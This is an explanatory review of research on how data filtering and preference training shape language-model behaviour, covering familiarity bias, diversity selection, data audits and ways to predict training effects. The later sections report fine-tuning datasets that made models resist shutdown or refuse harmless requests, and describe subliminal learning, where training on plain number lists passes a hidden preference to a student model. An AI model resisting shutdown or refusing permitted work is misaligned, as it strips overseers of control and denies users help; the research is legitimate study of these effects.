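If raters like familiar text, preference training will make answers more alike even when the reward model learns their preferences perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this with HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs in which two answers to the same prompt had equal ratings for correctness. As a measure of familiarity, they used the average log-probability per token that a pretrained model gave each answer. They assumed that

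reward = true quality + α × log p(answer) + noise,

where α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. Taken literally, 0.57 means that if one answer's tokens are typically twice as probable as the other's, raters will prefer it about 60 percent of the time.

The earlier formula for the RLHF optimum shows what such a preference could do. With this reward, the probability of an answer becomes proportional to

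p(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β).

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the share of the most common joke rises to 66 percent. If α is four times β, it rises to 92 percent. Even a slight preference for familiar text among raters can therefore make the model tell the same joke almost every time. The effect matters less when one answer is clearly better, because the difference in true quality then counts for more.

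The argument explains why jokes and stories are especially prone to repetition, but the estimate doesn't show that raters' tastes cause most of it. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimate uses the average per token. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7, a much milder effect. The raters may also have had good reasons for their choices. The paired answers were equally correct but not necessarily equally clear, and predictable prose is often easier to read.

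Models can still produce much of the variety that seems to have disappeared. *Verbalized Sampling* introduces a prompt that asks for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. People rated how different the jokes in a pair were on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 when the model was asked for one joke at a time and 3.01 with the new prompt. Asking for a list of jokes without probabilities gave 2.93, so for jokes most of the benefit came from asking for several at once.

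Other research has found the same gap between what a model can describe and what it does. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose among options that should have come up equally often. More than 94 percent of separate calls gave the same option.

### Selecting for variety makes text shorter

A developer could instead select training answers for variety. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including DivPO. For each prompt, DivPO pairs the most distinctive high-quality answer, as the preferred one, with the least distinctive low-quality answer, as the rejected one.

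Selecting for variety can also make text shorter. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) applied DivPO to very short stories and found that the chosen stories were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. Common measures of variety, such as the distinct score, give higher scores to shorter texts. The reward model that judged quality also slightly favored shorter stories, unlike the reward models that preferred long answers. After training on these pairs, the models wrote shorter stories.

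A different measure of variety had a similar bias. In *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried choosing fine-tuning examples that would change a model's weights in different ways. In their early tests, existing methods for this prioritized examples with short responses.

Deshpande and colleagues' remedy was to compare only stories of nearly equal length. A model first wrote a story containing three given words, then rewrote it with a new plot, new characters and a different opening, in the same number of words. The researchers kept a pair only if the second story

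- scored at least as high for quality as the median first story,
- scored higher than its own first version for both quality and variety, and
- differed from the first version by no more than five words.

Slightly more than 3,000 of the 200,000 pairs from each model passed. The researchers used the 3,000 with the largest gains in variety to train the model with DPO, with the second story as the preferred one. The second stories were on average only 1.35 words shorter than the first.

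In one test, each trained model was asked 100 times to invent a person. The table shows how many different names, cities and occupations each model produced, and a reward model's score for the quality of its stories.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | DivPO | Equal lengths | OLMo-2-7B, before | DivPO | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 65 | 61 | 69 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Cities | 33 | 31 | 42 | 31 | 30 | 27 |
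| Occupations | 41 | 39 | 49 | 52 | 55 | 61 |
| Story quality | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.146 |

Controlling for length helped in most cases, and the larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But OLMo named fewer cities than before. Deshpande and colleagues write that their method raised the quality of Llama's stories, though their figures show a small drop.

Although the two stories in each pair were equal in length, the trained models wrote longer stories than before. The researchers suspect that too many of the pairs consisted of two long stories. The added length complicates the results because their main measure of variety for stories favors longer text. They therefore also ranked each story against others with the same number of words, and most of the improvement remained.

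Human raters mostly agreed that the stories had become more varied, though the evidence is limited. Two of the four raters had worked on the study. The other two judged the new method's stories more varied than DivPO's in 52 and 73 percent of comparisons.

### Does less variety mean fewer mistakes?

A developer might not mind losing variety if the missing answers were wrong. The comparison by Janiak and colleagues gives this idea some support, since the two methods with the least varied answers, DPO and KTO, also made the fewest factual errors. But ORPO made fewer errors than supervised fine-tuning without giving less varied answers. And when the higher temperature made the supervised model's answers nearly four times as varied, the share that were factually worse than the reference rose only from 23.9 to 26.0 percent. Fewer errors don't seem to require much loss of variety. (The judge agreed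 with people about facts only 77.6 percent of the time, so small differences between methods don't mean much.)

When a question has one right answer, less varied answers help only if the model is usually right. Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital 70 percent of the time and Sydney 30 percent. Squaring the probabilities, as in the joke example, makes the model more consistent and raises the share of correct answers to 84 percent. If the model starts with Canberra at 40 percent and Sydney at 60, squaring also makes it more consistent but lowers that share to 31 percent.

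An open-ended request has many good answers, so giving the same one every time doesn't remove mistakes. Some tasks require variety. A model that simulates 1,000 survey respondents is wrong if they all give the most common answer, even if each answer is plausible on its own. Adding variety can do more harm on other tasks. Deshpande and colleagues warn against using their models for medical advice or legal reasoning, where an unusual answer may be false.

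A training set needs varied questions even when each question has one right answer. *Verbalized Sampling* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 competition-style mathematics problems that GPT-4.1 wrote and another model solved. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.2 percent on three mathematics tests. It averaged 26.1 percent after training on problems that GPT-4.1 had written one at a time, and 32.7 percent when GPT-4.1 had written them five at a time with a probability for each.

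## How can side effects be found in the data before training?

A developer can find many side effects by comparing the examples that a filter keeps with those it removes. This comparison, called a data audit, takes little compute next to a training run, but the developer has to do it before deleting the removed examples.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a list of attributes, written before anyone looks at the results. Someone who measures a hundred attributes and then decides which to report will find several that changed by chance, and can leave out unwelcome results. The list should also define how each attribute is measured, for example by stating which words count as hedges.

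The developer then uses the same tools to score the kept examples, the removed examples, and a random subset of the original data that is the same size as the kept set. The sizes match because some measures, such as the distinct score, depend on the amount of text. The random subset also shows how much each attribute changes by chance.

For each attribute, the developer calculates

standardized difference = (mean in kept data − mean in original data) / standard deviation in original data,

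which puts words and percentages on one scale. Groups such as refusals or texts in a dialect also need their own keep rates, with intervals to show the uncertainty.

Finally, the developer repeats the comparison at several thresholds and within each source. Gao found a loss of book-like pages under strict filtering, which an audit at one mild threshold would have missed.

### A worked example with invented numbers

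Suppose a developer has 100,000 answers, half from a technical forum and half from casual chats, and a helpfulness filter keeps 40,000 of them. Answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words. The numbers in this example are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals.

| Attribute | All answers | Kept answers | Standardized difference | Keep rate of answers with the attribute |
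|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 180 words | 208 words | +0.28 | n/a |
| Contains a list | 25% | 32.5% | +0.17 | 52% (51.4–52.6) |
| Contains a hedge | 30% | 24% | −0.13 | 32% (31.5–32.5) |
| Is a refusal | 4% | 1.25% | −0.14 | 12.5% (11.5–13.6) |
| Is in African American English (AAE) | 0.4% | 0.22% | −0.03 | 22% (18.2–26.3) |

Dialect has by far the smallest standardized difference, yet the filter removed 78 percent of the AAE answers, leaving 88. Chance can't explain this, because a random subset of 40,000 answers would contain about 160 in AAE, and 95 percent of such subsets would contain between 141 and 179.

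The next table shows the same comparison within each source. The filter kept 30,000 of the 50,000 forum answers and 10,000 of the 50,000 chat answers.

| Attribute | Forum, all | Forum, kept | Chat, all | Chat, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (words) | 220 | 228 | 140 | 148 |
| Contains a list | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Contains a hedge | 30% | 24% | 30% | 24% |
| Is a refusal | 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 3.5% |
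| Is in AAE | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.70% | 0.60% |

Lists didn't become more common within either source. They increased overall because the filter kept more of the forum, where lists are common. The decrease in hedging is the same in both sources, so the mix of sources can't explain it, and the developer should look at how the helpfulness scorer treats hedged answers. The change in the mix of sources accounts for 20 of the 28 words of added length, and selection within sources accounts for the other 8.

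The audit is inconclusive on whether the filter treats AAE differently within a source. Most of the AAE answers came from the chats, so the sources' keep rates alone would have left 100 of the 400, or 25 percent. The filter kept 22 percent, and the interval for that rate includes 25 percent. Even if it treats AAE no differently within a source, the filter still removed most of the AAE answers.

The table also can't show whether losing refusals is good. The developer would have to count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

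### An audit of real web filters

*AboutMe* used a similar approach to test ten filters, most of them at two cutoffs, on pages from 10.3 million websites. One filter gave higher scores to pages resembling those that Reddit users link to. Keeping only the top-scoring 10 percent of pages kept 43 percent of those by game developers, and removing only the lowest-scoring 10 percent removed 31 percent of those by home inspectors. If the scores were unrelated to occupation, both figures would be about 10 percent.

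Some of the differences between groups came from the topics they wrote about. A set of simple rules removed 28.3 percent of pages by organizations and 25.9 percent of those by individuals, partly because many organizations were online shops, whose pages score badly. But even among pages on the same topic, nearly all the filters removed organizations' pages more often.

A language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Almost 30 percent of the Eastern Asian websites were about products and equipment, a topic that scored low. After adjustment for topic, length and other attributes, all four language detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores of any region. One reason was that the detectors mistook names of people, places and products for another language, though other pages did mix languages.

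### Small groups need large samples

Suppose one document in a thousand is in some dialect. A sample of 10,000 documents will contain about ten of them, though the number could easily be as low as 4 or as high as 17 by chance. If the filter keeps six of ten, the 95 percent interval for the dialect's keep rate runs from 31 to 83 percent, which is too wide to be much use. Estimating the rate to within about 5 percentage points can take nearly 400 documents in the dialect, which means sampling nearly 400,000 documents overall.

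Scoring that many documents takes little computing time. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that label documents on 18 attributes. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, labels a million documents in about 10 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, so 400,000 would take about four hours.

Finding documents in the dialect is harder. If a dialect classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of other documents, the sample of 10,000 will produce about 100 false alarms and contain only ten real cases. Speakers of the dialect can check the flagged documents, as they did for the AAE in C4, and the developer can then run the filter on the confirmed ones. This avoids reading a huge random sample. However, the classifier may miss documents with only a few dialect features, and the filter may be less likely to remove those.

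### Tracking style in chosen and rejected answers

In preference data, the natural comparison is between chosen and rejected answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tracked attributes that a program can compute from an answer, sometimes along with the preceding conversation. These included length, formatting, the number of emojis, and phrases such as "I feel like".

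The team also compared accepted and rejected answers in rejection sampling, which here means best-of-n with a minimum reward. They measured the same features in the models' own answers after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues don't give a schedule for these checks. They updated the list of features continually and rebuilt the rejection-sampling data for each new model. They released 15 versions, about two to six weeks apart.

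They filtered preference pairs by how much the two answers differed in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would rely less on those differences. They also wrote a program that removed overused phrases, such as "OMG", and repaired broken formatting in the fine-tuning data and the prompts for reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60 percent. When emoji use rose too far, they changed the instructions to raters and the mix of data.

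It's hard to judge how well the emoji fix worked. The text describes spikes in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, but the appendix lists emoji in 15.9 and 16.7 percent of those versions' answers, compared with 27.8 percent for the first version. The text and appendix may be based on different sets of prompts. The appendix has no emoji figures for the versions after the fix, and the paper doesn't report how much chosen and rejected answers differed on any feature.

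The team found a clear case of a selection side effect. They had considered training on the prompts whose answers got the lowest average rewards, since these seemed the hardest. But long conversations got lower rewards whatever their difficulty, so this rule selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The team instead chose the prompts whose answers varied most in reward.

### How much does length reveal about the label?

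Comparing averages can miss complicated patterns, such as raters preferring answers of middling length. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, tested whether a model can use an attribute to predict the label. They fine-tuned one copy of a small language model, T5, to predict which of two answers won, given some information about them. They fine-tuned another copy with the information left blank. The usable information, in bits, is the average over test examples of

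log₂(probability of the correct label with the information) − log₂(probability without it).

For example, if a model assigns each answer a probability of 0.5 with no information, and typically assigns the winner 0.6 when given the answers' lengths, then length carries log₂(0.6 / 0.5), or about 0.26 bits.

The checklist has ten tests, grouped into five pairs of opposites. For example, a developer can assert that an attribute should help predict the label, or that it shouldn't. The threshold is 0.01 bits. The table shows the results for the difference in length between two answers in SHP, a collection of Reddit comments ranked by votes.

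| Question | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Do the full answers help predict the winner? | 0.117 |
| Does the length difference help on its own? | 0.066 |
| Do the answers help once they have equal lengths? | 0.031 |
| Do the answers add anything to the length difference? | 0.069 |
| Does the length difference add anything to the equal-length answers? | 0.073 |

Length alone was more than half as informative as the full text, though the text also contained other information. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, length carried only 0.037 bits. The third row is less reliable because Zhang and colleagues equalized lengths by repeating the shorter answer, and a model could learn to identify that answer from the repetition.

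An audit should look within individual sources even when the overall result is reassuring. In another test, the rarity of the words in an answer carried only 0.006 bits of information across the whole collection, but more than the 0.01-bit threshold in some specialist forums, including one for science questions.

To reduce the influence of length, the researchers removed every SHP pair in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other. This cut the data from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. They used DPO to train the language model Mistral-7B on the remaining pairs. Its answers averaged 56.6 words, compared with 108.8 after training on all the pairs. Preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, fell by only 0.11 percent.

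This is good evidence that the filter made answers shorter, but not that the answers stayed equally good. Preference accuracy is measured on answers already in the dataset, not on the new answers the model writes. The researchers didn't report whether those new answers were correct, or whether they had fewer hedges, more refusals or less variety. They also didn't report how the filter changed the mix of Reddit forums in the data.

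The length experiment also had no control trained on 110,000 random pairs, so some of the effect could come from using less data. In the same study, the researchers did use a random subset of equal size as a control when they removed harmlessness pairs whose labels were hard to predict. Preference accuracy was 64.6 percent with the filtered data and 60.7 percent with the random subset.

### Finding attributes that nobody listed

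A fixed list makes it easy to compare datasets. Idahl and colleagues applied theirs to 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a large web corpus. Even the "high" tier contained incomplete pages and pure marketing. But their 18 attributes don't include dialect, hedging or refusals, so an audit using only this list would miss three of the most important side effects. The researchers also trained their models on labels from other AI models and checked the results against Gemini 3 Pro instead of people, so errors that all these models share would go unnoticed.

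Other methods look for differences without a list. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), GPT-3 reads samples from two collections and suggests statements that are more often true of one than the other. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) uses a classifier to pick the most distinctive samples first, because random samples from similar collections may look alike. For preference data, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives readable principles that could explain raters' choices, and Movva and colleagues find features with a sparse autoencoder.

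Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a similar tool on any kind of text. They run each document through a language model and record which of about 61,500 labeled features appear in it. To compare two datasets, they subtract each feature's frequency in one from its frequency in the other and rank the differences. A language model then summarizes the differences and checks them against the texts. This method cost between an eighth and half as much as having language models compare the texts directly.

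The same method can reveal possible side effects before a filter exists, by finding attributes that occur together in the original data. The researchers hid ten texts with planted associations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 others. Their method found the associations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. A developer who knew that emojis and Croatian occurred together could predict that a filter against emojis would also remove Croatian text.

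With so many features, false alarms are a serious problem. If a developer tested each feature separately at the usual 5 percent level, about 3,000 would seem to differ between two random halves of the same dataset. Longer documents also have more chances to trigger each feature, so a filter that changes document length could appear to change thousands of features as well. Goodfire, the company that built the autoencoder, had also removed many features related to harmful content, which is a particular drawback for auditing toxicity filters.

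The two approaches work best together. A developer can search half of the data for unexpected differences, check for them in the other half, and add those found in both halves to the fixed list for the next audit.

### Can a classifier tell kept text from original text?

A developer can also test for any difference at all by training a classifier to tell two datasets apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

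1. Take equal numbers of examples from each dataset and label them by dataset.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test examples.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

With 10,000 test examples, guessing gives an accuracy between 49 and 51 percent about 95 percent of the time. A higher score is evidence that the datasets differ. The examples the classifier labels most confidently can help show how they differ.

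A classifier that tries to tell kept text from original text has limited accuracy, because the original data includes the kept examples. If a filter with a fixed threshold keeps a share k of the data, even a perfect classifier can't be right more than 1 − k/2 of the time. This limit is 80 percent when the filter keeps 40 percent of the data, but only 52.5 percent when it keeps 95 percent. Comparing kept text with removed text avoids the limit, but the classifier can then score well just by learning the filter's intended rule, so high accuracy doesn't prove there are side effects.

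When a classifier can tell two datasets apart, removing information from the text can help show why. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to distinguish C4 from FineWeb. It was right 87.4 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for two machine-learning researchers. Removing the formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy to 72.4 percent, and a simple classifier that used only word frequencies reached 63.5 percent, so the datasets differed in both formatting and vocabulary. Their developers also extracted text from web pages differently, so the results don't measure the effect of filtering alone.

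The test is very poor at detecting the loss of a small group. Suppose a filter removes every document in a dialect that makes up 0.1 percent of the data, and changes nothing else. The best possible classifier would be right 50.05 percent of the time, and distinguishing that from guessing would take almost 4 million test documents. Counting the dialect's documents would reveal the loss at once. More generally, *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron, 2016) found in simulations that a classifier's accuracy was less likely to reveal a difference than statistical tests designed to detect one.

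### How strongly will a model learn the shift?

Differences between datasets carry over into trained models in some form, but a data audit can't show how training will change each one. Mansour and Heckel took three models, each trained on a different web corpus, and had them write text from a one-token prompt. A classifier trained on the corpora matched this text to the right corpus 89.2 percent of the time, almost as often as it did for text from the corpora themselves (89.8 percent). But the accuracy could be the same if training amplified some differences and removed others, so it doesn't show what happened to hedging or dialect in particular.

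A model can also shift in ways that nobody would expect from the audited scores. In one of Meta's experiments, the team removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not directly earn a higher reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues think the model was imitating emojis from earlier in the conversations. That is plausible, but they don't describe a run with those emojis removed too. The reward model might also have favored a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis.

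In the invented example, the share of answers with a hedge fell from 30 to 24 percent. A model trained on the kept answers might hedge in 24 percent of its own answers, in 10 percent, or as often as it did before, and the audit results would be the same in all three cases.

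## Can a trained model's behaviour be predicted from its data?

A trained model's behaviour can sometimes be predicted from its data, but no method researchers have tested is reliable enough to replace training the model and checking what it does. A data audit shows how a filter changed the text, but a model can also pick up traits that neither an audit nor a careful reader would find in its training data.

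### Traits that no reader can see

The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran the experiment in these steps:

1. Tell a language model, the "teacher", that it loves wolves.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
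4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent with the best settings for one common instruction, even though the training data contained only numbers.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers teaches the student a similar shift, which makes it favor the animal too. The same direction means something different in another model, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between unrelated models.

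The signal is partly visible in how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random draw from the numbers that the teacher tended to write first. Small models trained on these sequences still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect. An audit that counted numbers might therefore detect some odd frequencies, but it wouldn't reveal that training on them would make the student fond of dogs.

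The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and it disappeared when they updated all the model's weights. It also mostly disappeared when the instruction at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers did so in only 12.9 percent once the researchers removed that instruction. Subliminal learning proves that hidden transfer is possible, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary training is affected.

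Predicting a trained model's behaviour from its data matters for filtering. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that choosing a subset of ordinary data can itself pass on a trait.

### Imitating training with average activations

If training shifts a model's internal activity in a consistent direction, a developer might be able to estimate that direction and apply it without training the model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Data to Behavior*, for a task they call Data2Behavior.

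The untrained model first reads each of the n training examples. At every layer, the researchers record its activations at the last token, which form a list of numbers h_i, and take the average:

h̄ = (h_1 + h_2 + ... + h_n) / n.

They then ask the same untrained model some test questions. As it answers, they add a multiple of the average to its activations, a, at every layer:

new activations = a + α × h̄.

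The scaling factor α sets the strength of the push. The predicted rate of a behavior in the trained model is the share of answers that show that behavior, such as naming a panda as the favorite animal.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four datasets that people and language models had screened to remove any visible link to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target when asked for a favorite animal, place or leader.

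| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions were close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, the direction was right, but the predicted share was 22 percent and the actual share was 98.4 percent. For New York, the prediction was a rise, but the share fell. Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered it even further, to 0.8 percent, so most of the drop probably came from fine-tuning in general, an effect that adding an average to the activations doesn't reproduce.

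These results probably also overstate the method's accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the "best result", without explaining what made it best. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet has no outcome to compare predictions with, and the choice of α makes a big difference. In one test with four training examples, the prediction for Reagan was 17.6 percent at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model began to write nonsense. If "best" means "highest", the method can never predict a decrease, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The error on New York would then have been unavoidable.

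A second test measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. The rate was 40.75 percent before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions that didn't discuss safety, it was 44.85 percent, while the method predicted 52.10. After fine-tuning on similar data that did discuss safety, it was 41.85 percent, while the method predicted 47.25. The method correctly predicted which dataset would raise the rate more, but it greatly overstated both increases.

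In the same test, subtracting the average for the data that discussed safety (α = −2) raised the unsafe rate to 48.00 percent, slightly more than adding it did, which counts against the method. Some of the predicted harm may therefore come simply from disturbing the model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adding random values lowered the rate.

The method's main advantage is that it takes less computing time than fine-tuning, between 10 and 27 percent as much in four comparisons. But the savings were small in absolute terms. On the panda data, the prediction took about 7 minutes, while fine-tuning took 42 minutes on one chip and would have let the developer measure the trained model's behaviour directly. The method would be more useful before a long and expensive run, but the researchers didn't test that.

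Wang and colleagues also didn't test length, hedging or dialect. Length would be easy to test, since a developer could ask ordinary questions and count the words in the answers. For a filter, it would probably make more sense to add the average activation for the kept examples minus the average for all examples, which cancels whatever the two sets have in common. This difference is the selection shift in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues add the whole average, including the parts unrelated to selection.

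### Predicting effects by reading the data

A simpler approach is to show someone the data and ask how a model trained on it will behave. In November 2026, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues published *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects*, along with 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that have unexpected effects. Many look like ordinary training data. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

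Ye and colleagues chose 64 of the datasets and asked 21 machine-learning researchers to predict their effects from a list of eight, which included resisting shutdown and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Many datasets had several of these effects, so a random guess was right 50 percent of the time. The researchers were right in 63 percent of 168 trials. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86 percent.

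The model's score is less impressive than it looks. When it missed the effect that a dataset was meant to have, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. The model still did much better than the researchers when only the intended effect counted as correct. It was right 57 percent of the time and they were right 21 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

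The researchers might have done better with more effort. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and in most trials they looked at only 10 of its roughly 150 examples. Ye and colleagues also set out to collect data whose effects are hard to foresee, so people may do better on an ordinary filtered dataset. Some of the effects didn't recur when the team trained on the same data again, so no reader could have predicted them from the data.

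Since all 64 datasets had at least one effect, the study can't show how often readers would predict an effect for a dataset that has none. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked the harder question of whether a particular problem would appear at all. They fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets and tested them for 16 problems. Two of these, refusing harmless requests and dropping caveats from uncertain conclusions, are side effects that a filter could plausibly cause.

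On a test with equal numbers of real and absent effects, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time, no better than chance. The same model had scored 86 percent in the other study, which used different datasets and where it had to choose the most likely effect from a short list. That is much easier than judging whether an effect will occur, as this test required.

Chen and colleagues' best method scored 0.80, meaning that 80 percent of the time it gave a higher probability to a problem that appeared after training than to one that didn't. It combined a language model's report on the dataset with other information, mainly how often each problem had appeared in earlier training runs. A version that never looked at the data scored 0.74, so reading the data helped, but much of the method's accuracy came from knowing which problems are common.

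### How to set up a pilot run

In a pilot run, researchers train a small model on the filtered data and measure its behaviour instead of guessing. They should compare it with a model trained on a random sample of the original data of the same size, measured in tokens if the filter changes the length of documents.

Without a comparison to random deletion, a developer can't tell the effect of a filter from the effect of having less data. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a filter on 1,000 conversations. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on all of them raised its rate of bad answers by 2.05 percentage points. When 244 conversations were deleted at random, the rate rose by 4.08 points. For GPT-4.1, the same deletion reduced the increase from 1.28 to 0.73 points, which was smaller than the increase with the filter.

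Swings like these are one reason to repeat each run with several random seeds. The seed determines the order of the data and, in pretraining, the model's starting weights, so two models trained on identical data with different seeds will behave slightly differently. The filter's effect has to be large compared with that difference, and a single run per filter, as in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, can't show whether it is.

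The developer then applies the audit's measures to the models' answers. In the invented audit, filtering lowered the share of hedged answers in the data from 30 to 24 percent. Suppose three small models trained on the filtered data hedge in 20, 22 and 24 percent of their answers, and three trained on random samples hedge in 27, 29 and 31 percent. The average difference is 7 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 2.5 to 11.5. The filter almost certainly reduces hedging in these models, but six runs aren't enough to show whether the reduction is larger or smaller than the 6-point drop in the data.

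A small pretrained model may not answer questions well enough for its answers to be a useful test of its behaviour. The developer can instead compare the models' losses on samples of each dialect, or briefly fine-tune all of them in the same way before testing for hedging and refusals.

### Do small runs predict larger ones?

The largest test of this is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 versions of pretraining data, including several strengths of quality filter. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination of size and data. The researchers measured how often they could predict which of two datasets would produce the better large model by comparing small models trained on each.

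Results from models with 150 million parameters identified the right dataset in about 80 percent of pairs. This is far better than guessing, but 25 datasets make 300 pairs, so about 60 of the predictions were wrong. Methods that extrapolated from several small model sizes did no better for the same amount of computing.

Results from small models predicted scores on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with very little training, but barely predicted scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, at any model size. Magnusson and colleagues found that a test was easier to predict when results varied little between seeds and a lot between datasets. If the same is true of style, length should be fairly easy to predict, because filters can change it a lot and it can be measured in every answer, while rare refusals should be harder to predict.

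They also got more information from small models by measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of counting how often it chose that answer. This made results predictable on two programming tests that had been far too hard for small models. A developer could similarly measure the probability of a refusal, which can change well before the model starts refusing.

All the main tests in *DataDecide* were multiple-choice, however, and none measured style or dialect. Other studies give reasons for caution even about general ability:

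- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of one web corpus and found that a slightly higher learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, reversed which was better. Using a far lower learning rate than usual made the rankings of 23 datasets by small and large models agree almost perfectly. But a model trained that gently learns very little, so it probably couldn't show how a finished model would write.
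- Mohri and colleagues, whose smallest model favored filters that hurt larger ones, also found that the more web text was available, the longer a model had to train before unfiltered text won, so there is no fixed size at which a pilot becomes safe.
- Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in how strict a quality filter should be. They found no clear trend as models and training runs grew, once they accounted for noise.

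*The Magic Correlations* (2026) provides the evidence closest to hedging. It examined how well models' confidence matched their accuracy. In models with 1 billion parameters, training on educational web pages lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but slightly improved the match between confidence and accuracy. Both effects were reversed in models with 240 million parameters, so a developer who used the smaller models to predict the larger ones would have been wrong about both. On science questions, however, confidence matched accuracy well at both sizes.

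Pilot runs on a small model look more promising for fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues found side effects in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other models, with up to 14 billion, on the same datasets. In 72 percent of cases, the effect appeared in all five. That fell to 53 percent for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict by reading, where a developer would most need a pilot.

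Chen and colleagues found that results from small models also improve forecasts. Three frontier models scored between 0.57 and 0.64 when they only read the data, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when they also saw results from weaker models trained on it. Most of the improvement came from seeing the first weaker model's results.

### Cost, coverage and false alarms

| | Reading the data | Adding average activations | Pilot runs |
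|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Minutes per dataset | 10 to 27% of a short fine-tuning run | About 14% of the full run, for six models at 15% of full size |
| What it can detect | Effects that a reader thinks of | Effects that resemble a constant push on the model | Any effect that appears at small size and that someone measures |
| False alarms | Frequent when the question is whether an effect will occur at all | Unknown | About 5% per attribute with a standard test |

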